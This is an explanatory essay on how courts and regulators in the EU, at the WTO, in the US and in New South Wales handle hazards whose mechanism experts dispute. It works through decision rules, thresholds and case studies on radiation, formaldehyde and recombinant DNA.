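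Later judgments have kept the minimum requirement for evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the higher court, held that national restrictions on novel foods cannot rest on purely hypothetical risk. But officials need less evidence to refuse approval when a producer has to prove a product safe before selling it. In 2007 the lower court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the Commission had not assessed research on a possible link to Parkinson's disease. Solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about safety could justify refusing approval even if the science remained unsettled. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2020) treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion as well as a source of power to act.

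The interim ban on virginiamycin never ended. In July 2003, EU ministers adopted a regulation to complete the phase-out of antibiotics as growth promoters, according to FeedNavigator's *EU bans growth promoters in animal feed* (2003).

### Beef hormones and world trade law

A government that restricts imported food to protect health must also comply with the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement). Article 5.1 requires it to base the restriction on a risk assessment. If the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows the government to act provisionally on the pertinent information it has, but it must seek the information it lacks and review the measure within a reasonable time.

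The United States and Canada used WTO rules to challenge an EU ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the panels that first decide trade disputes, ruled on the case in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). It held that a risk assessment does not have to reach a single conclusion or follow mainstream opinion. It said that governments usually rely on the mainstream, but that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially if the danger is imminent and threatens life.

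The EU lost anyway, because its evidence did not concern the disputed link. It had cited work by IARC and individual scientists on whether these hormones can cause cancer in general, but the dispute was over whether the small residues in meat from treated cattle do. One expert advising the panel, George Lucier, did estimate the risk from the oestrogen added to promote growth, at between zero and one in a million. The panel misread this as the risk from all the oestrogen in the meat. The WTO's appeal judges corrected the panel but found no bad faith. They also decided that Lucier's estimate, which did not come from studies of such residues, could not outweigh the studies that found the hormones safe. A government that wants to follow a minority of experts therefore needs research from them on the disputed step, however reputable they are.

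The Appellate Body also excluded what it called theoretical uncertainty, the doubt that always remains because science can never prove a substance completely safe. It refused to let governments act on a doubt that applies equally to everything, as did the Court of First Instance four years later.

After losing, the EU commissioned more research. It then banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently and the other five provisionally under Article 5.7. The United States and Canada kept their trade sanctions, which the EU challenged. The dispute returned to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose report, *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008), explains the difference between insufficient evidence and scientific controversy.

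Evidence is insufficient if its gaps prevent anyone from making an adequate risk assessment. If scientists have enough evidence for an assessment but interpret it differently, their disagreement alone does not make Article 5.7 apply. The government can still restrict the product, but only under Article 5.1, based on a risk assessment that may follow the minority view.

This is similar to the difference between an untested causal link and a disputed one. With bisphenol A, evidence is missing on how the chemical acts on Th17 cells, while experts dispute the link from those cells to disease. A causal chain can contain both kinds of link, and the legal question is whether the gaps make it impossible to assess the whole risk adequately.

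A government that argues the evidence is insufficient because its experts disagree may lose to an opponent who produces a competent risk assessment. If it relies on Article 5.1 instead, it needs a full risk assessment of its own. It can then keep the measure as long as the evidence still supports it, and it has no specific duty to continue looking for more evidence.

Evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient. In the 2008 case, the panel required a "critical mass" of new findings before it would accept that this had happened for the five hormones. The Appellate Body thought that too strict. New evidence from a qualified and respected source was enough if it called the earlier conclusions into question, even if it did not overturn them. The science had to be legitimate by the standards of its own field, but it could be a minority view.

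The Appellate Body also objected to two of the panel's expert advisers because they had taken part in the international safety evaluations that the EU was disputing. The panel was asking them to judge criticism of their own work, although neither man's competence was in doubt. One of them, Alan Boobis, later helped to update the mode-of-action framework.

The Appellate Body could not decide whether the provisional ban was lawful, because the panel had applied the wrong tests and the facts remained contested. The EU and the United States reached a deal on beef imports in 2009. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, but its reports remain the fullest account of what the SPS Agreement requires.

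### Lead and benzene in the United States

The United States has no general precautionary principle, so an agency's power depends on the wording of each statute. Two cases about dangerous chemicals show how much the wording matters.

In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Everyone accepted that lead was poisonous and that cars emitted it. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, denied that exhaust added enough lead to people's blood to harm them, given how much they already took in from food, water and old paint. Studies of people living near busy roads were inconsistent.

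The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that people can be in danger before anyone has been hurt. Where a statute was precautionary and the evidence was at the frontiers of science, the court would not insist on "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". EPA could draw conclusions from suspected relationships and theoretical projections based on imperfect data. It could also act on a lower probability of harm if the harm would be greater. Congress approved of this reading and in 1977 changed the statute's wording to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, roughly tracking the fall in leaded petrol use, which strongly suggests that EPA had been right about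 the disputed link.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but OSHA had little evidence about doses below ten parts per million. It assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA had to show, before lowering the limit, that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old one.

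These justices did not require certainty or an exact number. They thought that a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion chance. OSHA could also make cautious assumptions about carcinogens if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them, even if they led it to protect workers too much. OSHA estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987.

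The phrase "more likely than not" is hard to apply when experts dispute the mechanism. Suppose experts give a 20% chance that a chemical can cause a fatal disease and agree that, if it can, it will kill one worker in 100. The average risk is 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, or one in 500, which is twice the level that the justices were willing to call significant. But there is also an 80% chance that the workers face no risk. The agency may act if doubt about the mechanism counts as part of the risk, but not if it has to show that the mechanism is probably real. The justices did not have to choose between these readings, because nobody disputed that benzene can cause leukaemia. An agency facing a disputed mechanism would do better to rely on what the justices wrote about cautious assumptions, and to show that a respectable group of scientists accepts the mechanism.

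### Choosing among experts in American courts

Once an American agency has the power to act, courts give it wide freedom to choose among experts. *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) concerned a half-built dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. State biologists had suggested in a memorandum that the dam would harm fish more than the Army Corps of Engineers had predicted. Opponents wanted the Corps to write a new supplement to its environmental impact statement. The Corps had examined the memorandum, and its specialists disputed the findings. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if judges would find the other side more persuasive. The Corps still had to consider the new information seriously before dismissing it.

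This freedom equally protects agencies that see no hazard. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would release nothing harmful, though nobody had yet built such a repository. The Court upheld the assumption, partly because the Commission had considered the uncertainties and disclosed them. It wrote that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

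Agencies still lose if they skip a step or give poor reasons, as EPA found with glyphosate in 2022.

For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They would resolve any new dispute over whether "endanger" includes a harm that nobody has observed, though they would still have to respect discretion that Congress had clearly given to the agency.

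Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact after the ruling. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway in Utah, the Court explained that judges interpret statutes independently but should defer to an agency's scientific and predictive judgements, and it quoted *Baltimore Gas* in support. An agency can therefore still choose between two groups of toxicologists who disagree, but stretching an old statute to cover a new kind of hazard has become riskier.

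Under American law, a rule stays in force until the agency changes it, and the agency has to give reasons for the change. The agency usually does not have to label a restriction provisional or set a date for reviewing it. Some statutes add duties. Under the law on environmental impact statements, for example, an agency with work still to do must consider whether significant new information calls for a supplement to the statement.

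### A phone mast in Sydney

In 2006 a court in New South Wales set out a two-part test for applying the precautionary principle. Hornsby Shire Council had refused to let the phone company Telstra build a mobile phone base station in the Sydney suburb of Cheltenham, where residents feared that its radiation would harm them. In *Telstra v Hornsby*, Justice Brian Preston held that the principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage.

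If both conditions hold, the decision-maker has to assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it is absent or negligible. If the developer fails to show this, the threat becomes one consideration among others, and refusal is not automatic. The response has to be proportionate, and Preston favoured measures that officials can adjust as they learn more.

The phone mast did not meet the first condition. The experts predicted exposures far below the limits in the Australian safety standard, and Preston found no adequate scientific basis for a threat of serious harm. The residents' fear was genuine, but he did not accept it as a substitute for evidence, and he approved the mast. Scientists need not all agree that a threat exists, but data, and not only a hypothesis or intuition, must make it reasonably plausible.

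Under Preston's test, people seeking precaution must first show that one side's evidence describes a plausible and serious harm. The order of the two conditions prevents the common error of treating a dispute among scientists as sufficient reason for precaution.

### Harms that nobody has observed

None of these decisions settles what a regulator may do about a mechanism supported only by theory. Regulators could count resistant bacteria in *Pfizer* and measure lead in people's blood in *Ethyl*. Under these rulings, regulators may act on incomplete observations but not on conjecture. A detailed argument from well-tested principles about something nobody has built yet falls between the two. *Baltimore Gas* comes closest, because the agency was predicting how an unbuilt repository would behave, but a statute required it to look ahead, and it predicted that the repository would be safe.

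A regulator who fears a harm whose mechanism experts dispute would have a stronger legal case if experiments had tested at least some links in the causal chain. For example, biologists can test whether enzymes break down mirror-image proteins without building a mirror bacterium. A legislature can also remove much of the difficulty by passing a statute that authorises action on a specified hazard, as some have begun to do for AI.

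| | Evidence needed to act | Relying on a minority | Duties afterwards | Theory alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Adequate scientific support, short of proof | Allowed; departing from the official committee requires reasons of equal scientific quality | Review provisional food measures within a reasonable time | Conjecture barred; a detailed theory untested in court |
| World trade law | A risk assessment, or pertinent information if evidence is insufficient | Allowed if the source is qualified and respected and its work addresses the specific risk | Under Article 5.7, seek more information and review | Theoretical uncertainty barred; a specific theoretical mechanism unsettled |
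| United States | Depends on the statute: "endanger" in *Ethyl*, "significant risk" in the Benzene case | Allowed if the experts are qualified and the choice is reasonable | No general duty to review; reasons needed for any change | Some projection allowed in *Ethyl* and *Baltimore Gas*; no general rule |
| New South Wales | A plausible threat of serious or irreversible damage, plus considerable uncertainty | Allowed; scientists need not be unanimous | Proportionate measures, preferably adjustable | Bare hypothesis not enough; a detailed theory untested in court |

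## Choosing a rule for the decision

The law usually leaves regulators free to act or to wait while qualified experts disagree, so they need a rule for turning the experts' probabilities into a decision. Different rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts. Suppose a measure would cost $20 billion. If the disputed mechanism is real, it will cause $100 billion of damage, and the measure would prevent half of that. If the mechanism is not real, the measure would have no benefit.

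| Total cost, in billions of dollars | Mechanism real | Mechanism not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

### The action threshold

Economists usually recommend the option that costs less on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Call the probability that the mechanism is real p. Waiting costs 100p on average. Acting costs 20 for certain, plus the 50 of damage that the measure fails to prevent if the mechanism is real. Acting is therefore cheaper when

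20 + 50p < 100p

20 < 50p

p > 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

This 40% is the action threshold, the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent if the mechanism is real.

Averaging the answers of the divided panel described earlier gives 46% by one method and 30% by another. At 46%, the expected cost is $46 billion for waiting and $43 billion for acting, so the regulator should act. At 30%, it is $30 billion for waiting and $35 billion for acting, so the regulator should wait. The hazard is the same in both cases, so the regulator should tell ministers that the choice depends on how the analyst averaged the answers.

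Each measure has its own threshold. One that cost $500 million and prevented the same $50 billion of damage would be worth taking at a probability of 1%, while one that cost $60 billion and prevented $90 billion would need 67%. Officials therefore can't decide whether the evidence is "strong enough" until they say which measure they are considering.

The calculation also treats a $100 billion loss as exactly a hundred times as bad as a $1 billion loss. A government might reasonably consider it worse, since very large losses can bankrupt insurers and overwhelm hospitals. Suppose officials count every dollar of cost beyond the first $50 billion twice. If the mechanism is real, waiting counts as $150 billion and acting as $90 billion, so acting saves $60 billion. If it isn't, acting still wastes $20 billion. The threshold falls to 20 ÷ (60 + 20) = 25%, and the regulator should act at either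 average.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Worst-case reasoning ignores probabilities, which makes it tempting when half the experts give a probability of 90% and the other half 2%. The regulator compares the worst result of each option and picks the less bad one. At worst, acting costs $70 billion and waiting costs $100 billion, so the regulator acts.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is less pessimistic. Regret is how much more an option costs than the option that turns out to be best. If the mechanism is real, acting is best, and waiting has a regret of 100 − 70 = 30. If it isn't real, waiting is best, and acting has a regret of 20. The largest possible regret is smaller for acting (20) than for waiting (30), so this rule also favours acting.

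A regulator who adopts either rule to avoid guessing a probability still decides as if they had guessed one. A regulator who reasons from the worst case decides as if the mechanism were certain to be real, and would spend $49 billion to prevent $50 billion of damage even if every expert thought the mechanism almost impossible. With two options, a regulator who minimises regret decides as if the mechanism had a 50% chance of being real, and acts whenever the measure costs less than half of the damage it would prevent.

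Minimax regret has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the regulator could also promote the product, which would earn $15 billion if the mechanism is not real and cost $130 billion if it is. The best result if the mechanism is not real is now a gain of $15 billion, so the largest regret from acting rises to $35 billion. The largest regret is still $30 billion from waiting, and it is $60 billion from promotion, so the regulator now waits instead of acting.

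### Paying to find out first

A regulator may also be able to find out whether the mechanism is real before deciding. If a perfect experiment gave the answer at once, the regulator would act only if the mechanism was real, at a cost of 70, and would otherwise incur no cost. The average cost would be 70p, where p is the probability that the mechanism is real.

At 46%: 0.46 × 70 = 32.2, compared with 43 for acting now, a saving of $10.8 billion

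At 30%: 0.30 × 70 = 21, compared with 30 for waiting, a saving of $9 billion

These savings are the most anyone should pay for the answer. The two averages led to opposite decisions about the measure, but they give nearly the same value for research. Information is worth most at the threshold, where it would save $12 billion, because the regulator is most likely to choose wrongly there. At 2% it is worth $600 million.

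Real experiments sometimes give wrong results. Suppose one detects a real mechanism 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 8% of the time. If the initial probability that the mechanism is real is 30%, a positive result would raise it to 81% and a negative one would lower it to 9%, so the regulator would act on the first and wait on the second. With these error rates, the experiment is worth about $6 billion, still far more than any toxicology study costs. But if damage builds up while researchers work, the regulator has to subtract from that value the damage the measure would have prevented in the meantime.

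### Weak and strong precaution

Many governments refer to the precautionary principle instead of calculating a threshold, but its versions have very different requirements. The weak version appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They may still wait for other reasons. A government that declined to spend $20 billion because experts were not certain would breach the principle, but one that declined because 30% is below the 40% threshold would not.

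A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998 went much further. Their statement calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The threatened harm need not be serious, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The burden of proof falls on the proponent of the activity. In the example, a regulator who followed the statement would act at 46%, 30% and 2%, unless the manufacturer could prove that the mechanism did not exist.

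Most philosophical criticism targets strong versions like this one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a regulator is considering a ban on a food preservative that some toxicologists think causes cancer, but microbiologists say more people will die of food poisoning without it. The ban is then also an activity that threatens health, so if the regulator applied the principle evenly, they could neither allow the preservative nor ban it. Sunstein thinks people seldom notice this because they focus on whichever danger comes to mind most easily.

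The philosopher Daniel Steel answers in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must be proportionate, which involves two tests, consistency and efficiency. To meet the consistency test, a regulator has to state how serious a harm must be and how much evidence it needs, and the version of the principle that supports the ban must not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of the precautions that pass the first test. If animal studies link the preservative to cancer and the microbiologists have only a hunch about food poisoning, a version that requires animal evidence supports the ban. If the evidence on food poisoning is just as good, the ban fails and the regulator needs another precaution, perhaps allowing the preservative only in foods where botulism is a real danger.

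This answers Sunstein well when the evidence for one harm is much stronger than the evidence for the other. When both harms are serious and equally well supported, the regulator must again compare their sizes and probabilities, as the action threshold requires. Steel's flexibility can also be abused, since an official could try one standard of evidence after another until the favoured measure passed.

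Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that always preferring the option less likely to end in catastrophe conflicts with a set of basic conditions on rational choice. These include that people can rank their options consistently, and that they can trade some change in the chance of catastrophe against better or worse results elsewhere. The conflict with the second condition is easiest to see. If one option has a 1% chance of catastrophe and another has a 0.999% chance but costs a trillion dollars more, the rule requires choosing the more expensive option.

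Peterson argued that softer versions fail too. For example, a regulator that ignores differences in risk of less than a tenth of a percentage point could approve twenty relaxations of a safety rule, each adding 0.05 points. Together they would add one percentage point of risk, which the regulator would have refused in a single step.

The usual reply is to restrict the principle. Stephen Gardiner gives the clearest restrictions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapting them from the political philosopher John Rawls. Worst-case reasoning makes sense when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about potential gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and face alternatives that could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

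The $20 billion measure probably does not qualify. Answers of 2% and 90% arguably meet the first condition, but most governments care about $20 billion, and a large economy can survive a loss of $100 billion. A $500 million measure to protect a country's only source of drinking water would be much more likely to qualify. Restricting the principle in this way means accepting that precaution cannot rank every pair of options, as Peterson's theorem implies, and using it only where cost matters little. The restriction also creates an awkward boundary, where a small change in the facts can move a case from worst-case reasoning to averages and reverse the decision.

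### What earns a mechanism a hearing

Gardiner needs the word "realistic" because without it, anyone could defeat any proposal by imagining a catastrophe. Neil Manson compared such arguments to Pascal's wager in *The Precautionary Principle, the Catastrophe Argument, and Pascal's Wager* (1999). Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal reward makes belief in God worthwhile, and critics answered that another god might punish the same belief. Likewise, someone can always imagine that the precaution itself will end the world.

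Calculating expected values doesn't solve this. Suppose someone describes a mechanism that would destroy $40 quadrillion of future wealth, and a measure costing $20 billion would halve the loss. By this calculation, the measure is worth its cost if the mechanism has more than a one in a million chance of being real. But the decision then depends on whether the probability is nearer one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody can tell which for an untested mechanism.

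Ignoring any mechanism below some minimum probability, such as 1 in 100,000, requires the same impossible estimate and is easy to manipulate. Someone could divide a hazard with a 1% chance of being real into 2,000 detailed variants, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance, and a regulator who examined them one at a time would dismiss them all.

Looking at what supports the mechanism is more practical. David Resnik suggested in *Is the Precautionary Principle Unscientific?* (2003) that regulators judge plausibility by considerations such as whether a hypothesis fits existing knowledge and whether similar cases have occurred. A reasonable minimum for a disputed mechanism is that its proponents describe each link in the causal chain specifically enough to test, and that an experiment, a calculation or a closely related hazard supports at least one link. Their reasons must also favour this harm over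 its opposite. The claim that a new sweetener will somehow start a pandemic fails this last requirement, because there is no more reason to believe it than to believe the sweetener will prevent one.

Fit with existing knowledge is an imperfect test of a proposed mechanism. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner proposed that a protein alone, with no genes, could transmit scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. Many biologists thought this contradicted what they knew about infection, but the same kind of protein later turned out to cause mad cow disease. When Prusiner made his proposal, scrapie was already killing sheep, and experimenters could pass it from one animal to another. Conflict with theory is a poor reason to dismiss a mechanism when people have observed the harm, though it should count for much more when nobody has.

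The minimum should also depend on what the regulator is asked to do. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Such reactions were known to release energy, so the dispute was over whether one would sustain itself. Teller and two colleagues reported in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946) that the burning region would lose energy faster than it gained it. Checking took only some of a few physicists' time, so it made sense even on very little evidence. In the $20 billion example, if experts gave the mechanism a one in a thousand chance, the measure would be absurd, but settling the question would still be worth up to 0.001 × $30 billion, or $30 million.

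A reassuring calculation deserves some suspicion too, because the argument behind it may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error, and in that case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error alone contributes 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the calculated risk. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions helps more than refining the first. Physicists had such an argument when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, switched on in 2008, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and much denser stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

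These tests still leave a lot to judgement, and two careful regulators could disagree about whether a purely theoretical mechanism passes them. Neither Gardiner nor Steel removes that difficulty. A regulator can, however, publish the standard before applying it to a particular hazard.

### Default assumptions

Agencies already handle many ordinary disputes over mechanism with a default assumption, which is a mechanism they presume until evidence rebuts it. Under EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, assessors who do not know how a chemical causes tumours assume that the risk falls in a straight line from the doses studied down to zero dose. They can instead assume a threshold, a dose below which the chemical causes no cancer, if they have enough evidence for a mechanism that implies one. Defaults are one way to apply Peterson's suggestion, in a 2007 paper, that precaution makes better sense as guidance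 on what to believe than as a rule for acting.

A default spares an agency from arguing the same question again for every chemical and makes it harder to choose a standard to get a desired result. It can also encourage research. If an agency presumes harm, manufacturers have an incentive to pay for studies that might rebut that presumption, whereas a presumption of safety gives them a reason not to investigate.

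The effect of a presumption depends heavily on how strong the evidence must be to rebut it. In the $20 billion example, an agency that presumed the mechanism was real should drop the presumption once the probability that it was real fell below 40%. If the agency insisted on near-certainty that the mechanism was not real, it might keep the measure even at a probability of 10%, where acting costs $25 billion on average and waiting costs $10 billion.

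### Radiation and the straight line

The best-known default is the linear no-threshold model for radiation. Experts agree that high doses cause cancer. Under the model, half the dose carries half the extra risk, all the way down to zero, so no dose is completely safe. Experts disagree about whether the body fully repairs the damage from very small doses. If it does, there is a threshold below which radiation adds no cancer risk. A few scientists think small doses are beneficial.

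The US limit on radiation exposure for the public is 100 millirem a year above natural background, about the dose from ten chest X-rays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that receiving this dose every year would raise a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35% (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

A rise this small is very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding it, researchers would need to follow about 200,000 exposed people and 200,000 unexposed people for their whole lives, with no difference between the groups in smoking or diet. At a tenth of the dose, they would need a hundred times as many people. Nuclear workers provide better evidence because they receive larger doses. In a 2023 study of about 310,000 workers in three countries, David Richardson and colleagues found that deaths from solid cancers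 rose with dose even among those whose total was below 10,000 millirem. That supports the straight line at doses well below those of the atomic bomb survivors, but a person exposed at the public limit would still take a hundred years to receive 10,000 millirem.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the model in 1991 "as a policy matter", after acknowledging that scientists had not firmly established the effects of very low doses. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the model. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the model and a rule derived from it, known as ALARA, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". He also told the commission to consider fixed limits below which doses would be treated as safe.

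In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC kept the straight-line model because it could find no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It rejected fixed safe limits for cancer, citing an analysis that any threshold would be no higher than 1,000 millirem, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of radiation protection experts called the model accurate, while 73% thought the evidence about low doses inconclusive. The commission's decision is still reasonable. A widely doubted default can be worth keeping if no alternative has better support, and the survey shows uncertainty more than belief in a threshold.

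The commission proposes to abolish ALARA. It argues that operators have cut tiny doses without asking whether the effort was reasonable, and that discouraging nuclear power may do society more harm than the radiation would. The second argument is Sunstein's point about the dangers of precaution. Under the new rules, operators would not have to consider reducing a public dose below 25 millirem a year, and between 25 and 100 they could weigh costs against benefits. The general limit would stay at 100, though operators could apply for exceptions.

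Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, replies that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the commission should improve it (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Under the commission's own model, someone who received 25 millirem every year would face an extra lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,100, close to the 1 in 1,000 that US workplace regulators treat as significant. The commission expects actual doses to stay far lower because few people live at a plant's fence. It may be right, but the 25-millirem line then reflects a judgement about which risks are worth reducing, and the science of low doses does not determine that judgement.

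The action threshold depends on how many deaths the old rules prevent. The NRC estimates that the changes would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year, and US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. If the old rules prevent two deaths a year on the straight-line model, they are worth keeping if the model is at least 40% likely to be right at these doses (10.5 ÷ 26). If they prevent twenty, the threshold falls to 4%. The commission's case would be stronger with a published estimate of how far doses would rise under the changes.

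On 31 August 2026, the day public comments closed, a group of state attorneys general (2026) objected that the replacement for ALARA was too vague. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA at its own sites.

### Formaldehyde and the threshold

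EPA proposes to abandon the straight line for formaldehyde, a gas that escapes from the glues in plywood and furniture. Its final risk evaluation, released in December 2024, included an estimate of cancer risk that assumed no threshold. A year later, the *Revised Draft Executive Summary of the Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* (2025) proposed to regulate inhaled formaldehyde by the level that irritates the eyes and airways within minutes. EPA reasoned that, given how the chemical acts, people protected from irritation should not develop cancer either. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* reports that this would nearly double the allowable exposure, to 0.3 parts per million.

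The threshold is based on the theory that formaldehyde causes nasal tumours by injuring the lining of the nose, which then has to keep regrowing. If so, doses too low to cause injury should cause no extra tumours. On the rival theory, formaldehyde also damages DNA directly, and even a low dose adds some risk.

A rat experiment that Kerns and colleagues published in 1983 shows why experts still hold both views. The researchers exposed groups of more than 200 rats to different concentrations for up to two years. At 14.3 parts per million, 103 rats developed nasal cancer. A straight line from there to zero predicts about 40 cases at 5.6 parts per million, but there were only two. There were no cases at 2 parts per million, which is consistent with a threshold but also with a much shallower line drawn from zero to the two cases at 5.6. That line predicts only 0.7 of a case at 2 parts per million,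 so a group this size would have none about half the time. The experiment is strong evidence against a straight line at high doses but provides almost no evidence about low ones.

The injury theory also covers only the nose and throat. EPA's chemical assessment programme had also linked formaldehyde to myeloid leukaemia, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Formaldehyde Breaks Free from the Shackles of IRIS*, which welcomes the change. Those who doubt the leukaemia link may be right, but they need a separate argument, because injury to the nose cannot explain a cancer of the bone marrow.

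California's environmental health agency, OEHHA (2026), objects that a threshold is inconsistent with EPA's own cancer guidelines. An industry panel quoted in Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde* supports the change and prefers controlled experiments on volunteers to observational studies. Such experiments are good evidence about what irritates people's eyes, but they are far too short to show whether anyone gets cancer.

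EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* cites the agency's scientific advisers in support and says further peer review is unnecessary, although EPA has also acknowledged that its review panels gave divergent advice on some issues. That is weak support for replacing a presumption of no threshold with a presumption that one exists. Suppose the straight-line model gives a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 at some exposure, and experts are 90% confident that the exposure is below a threshold. A regulator who adopts the threshold would report zero risk, but the average risk is still 0.10 × 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the one-in-a-million benchmark that EPA used for people living near factories.

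Comments on the proposal closed on 2 February 2026, and EPA does not appear to have finalized it since. The agency still holds that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers. When it issued the proposal, it said it was continuing to work on rules to control that risk.

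## Choosing measures while the mechanism is unsettled

A decision rule can show whether a measure is worth its cost, but a regulator has to find the measure first. Two measures against the same hazard can have very different prospects when experts dispute the mechanism. In Soho in 1854, taking the handle off the pump made sense to anyone who thought the water dangerous, whatever was in it. Spreading lime made sense only if vapours caused cholera. Four questions help to tell such measures apart:

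1. Does the measure help whichever side is right?
2. Can officials undo it?
3. Will it produce evidence about the disputed link?
4. Does it work only if the mechanism is exactly as its proponents claim?

Benefits that don't depend on the mechanism lower the action threshold. The $20 billion measure described earlier would prevent $50 billion of damage if the mechanism is real, so its threshold was a 40% probability that the mechanism is real. If the measure also brought $15 billion of benefits either way, its net cost would be $5 billion and its threshold 10%. An official who can lift a restriction next year risks losing only a year of the restricted activity's benefits, and may learn enough in that year to make a better choice.

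Measures that depend on the details of a mechanism are easy to overrate. Suppose a mechanism is 50% likely to be real and, if real, works in one of two equally likely ways. A measure that blocks only one of them has a 25% chance of doing any good, so 25% is the probability to compare with the threshold.

Few measures do well on all four questions, but a measure that does poorly on one may still be worth adopting. For example, a vaccine against a single virus may be worth having even though it doesn't protect against any other virus.

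### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, usually a laboratory strain of *E. coli* related to bacteria in everyone's gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to do this with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after the cancer researcher Robert Pollack warned him in 1971 that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread the virus's genes.

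Nobody had seen bacteria carrying foreign DNA harm anyone. Some biologists thought that a strain grown in laboratories for fifty years could not survive in the gut, and that viral DNA inside a bacterium could not enter human cells. Others thought that nobody knew enough to say so. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risk, since there was hardly any evidence of actual risk.

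As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the pause. It was easy to undo and lasted only until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary tidy laboratory (P1) to one with airlocks and sealed cabinets (P4). For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred a strain that died in bile salts and needed nutrients the gut did not supply.

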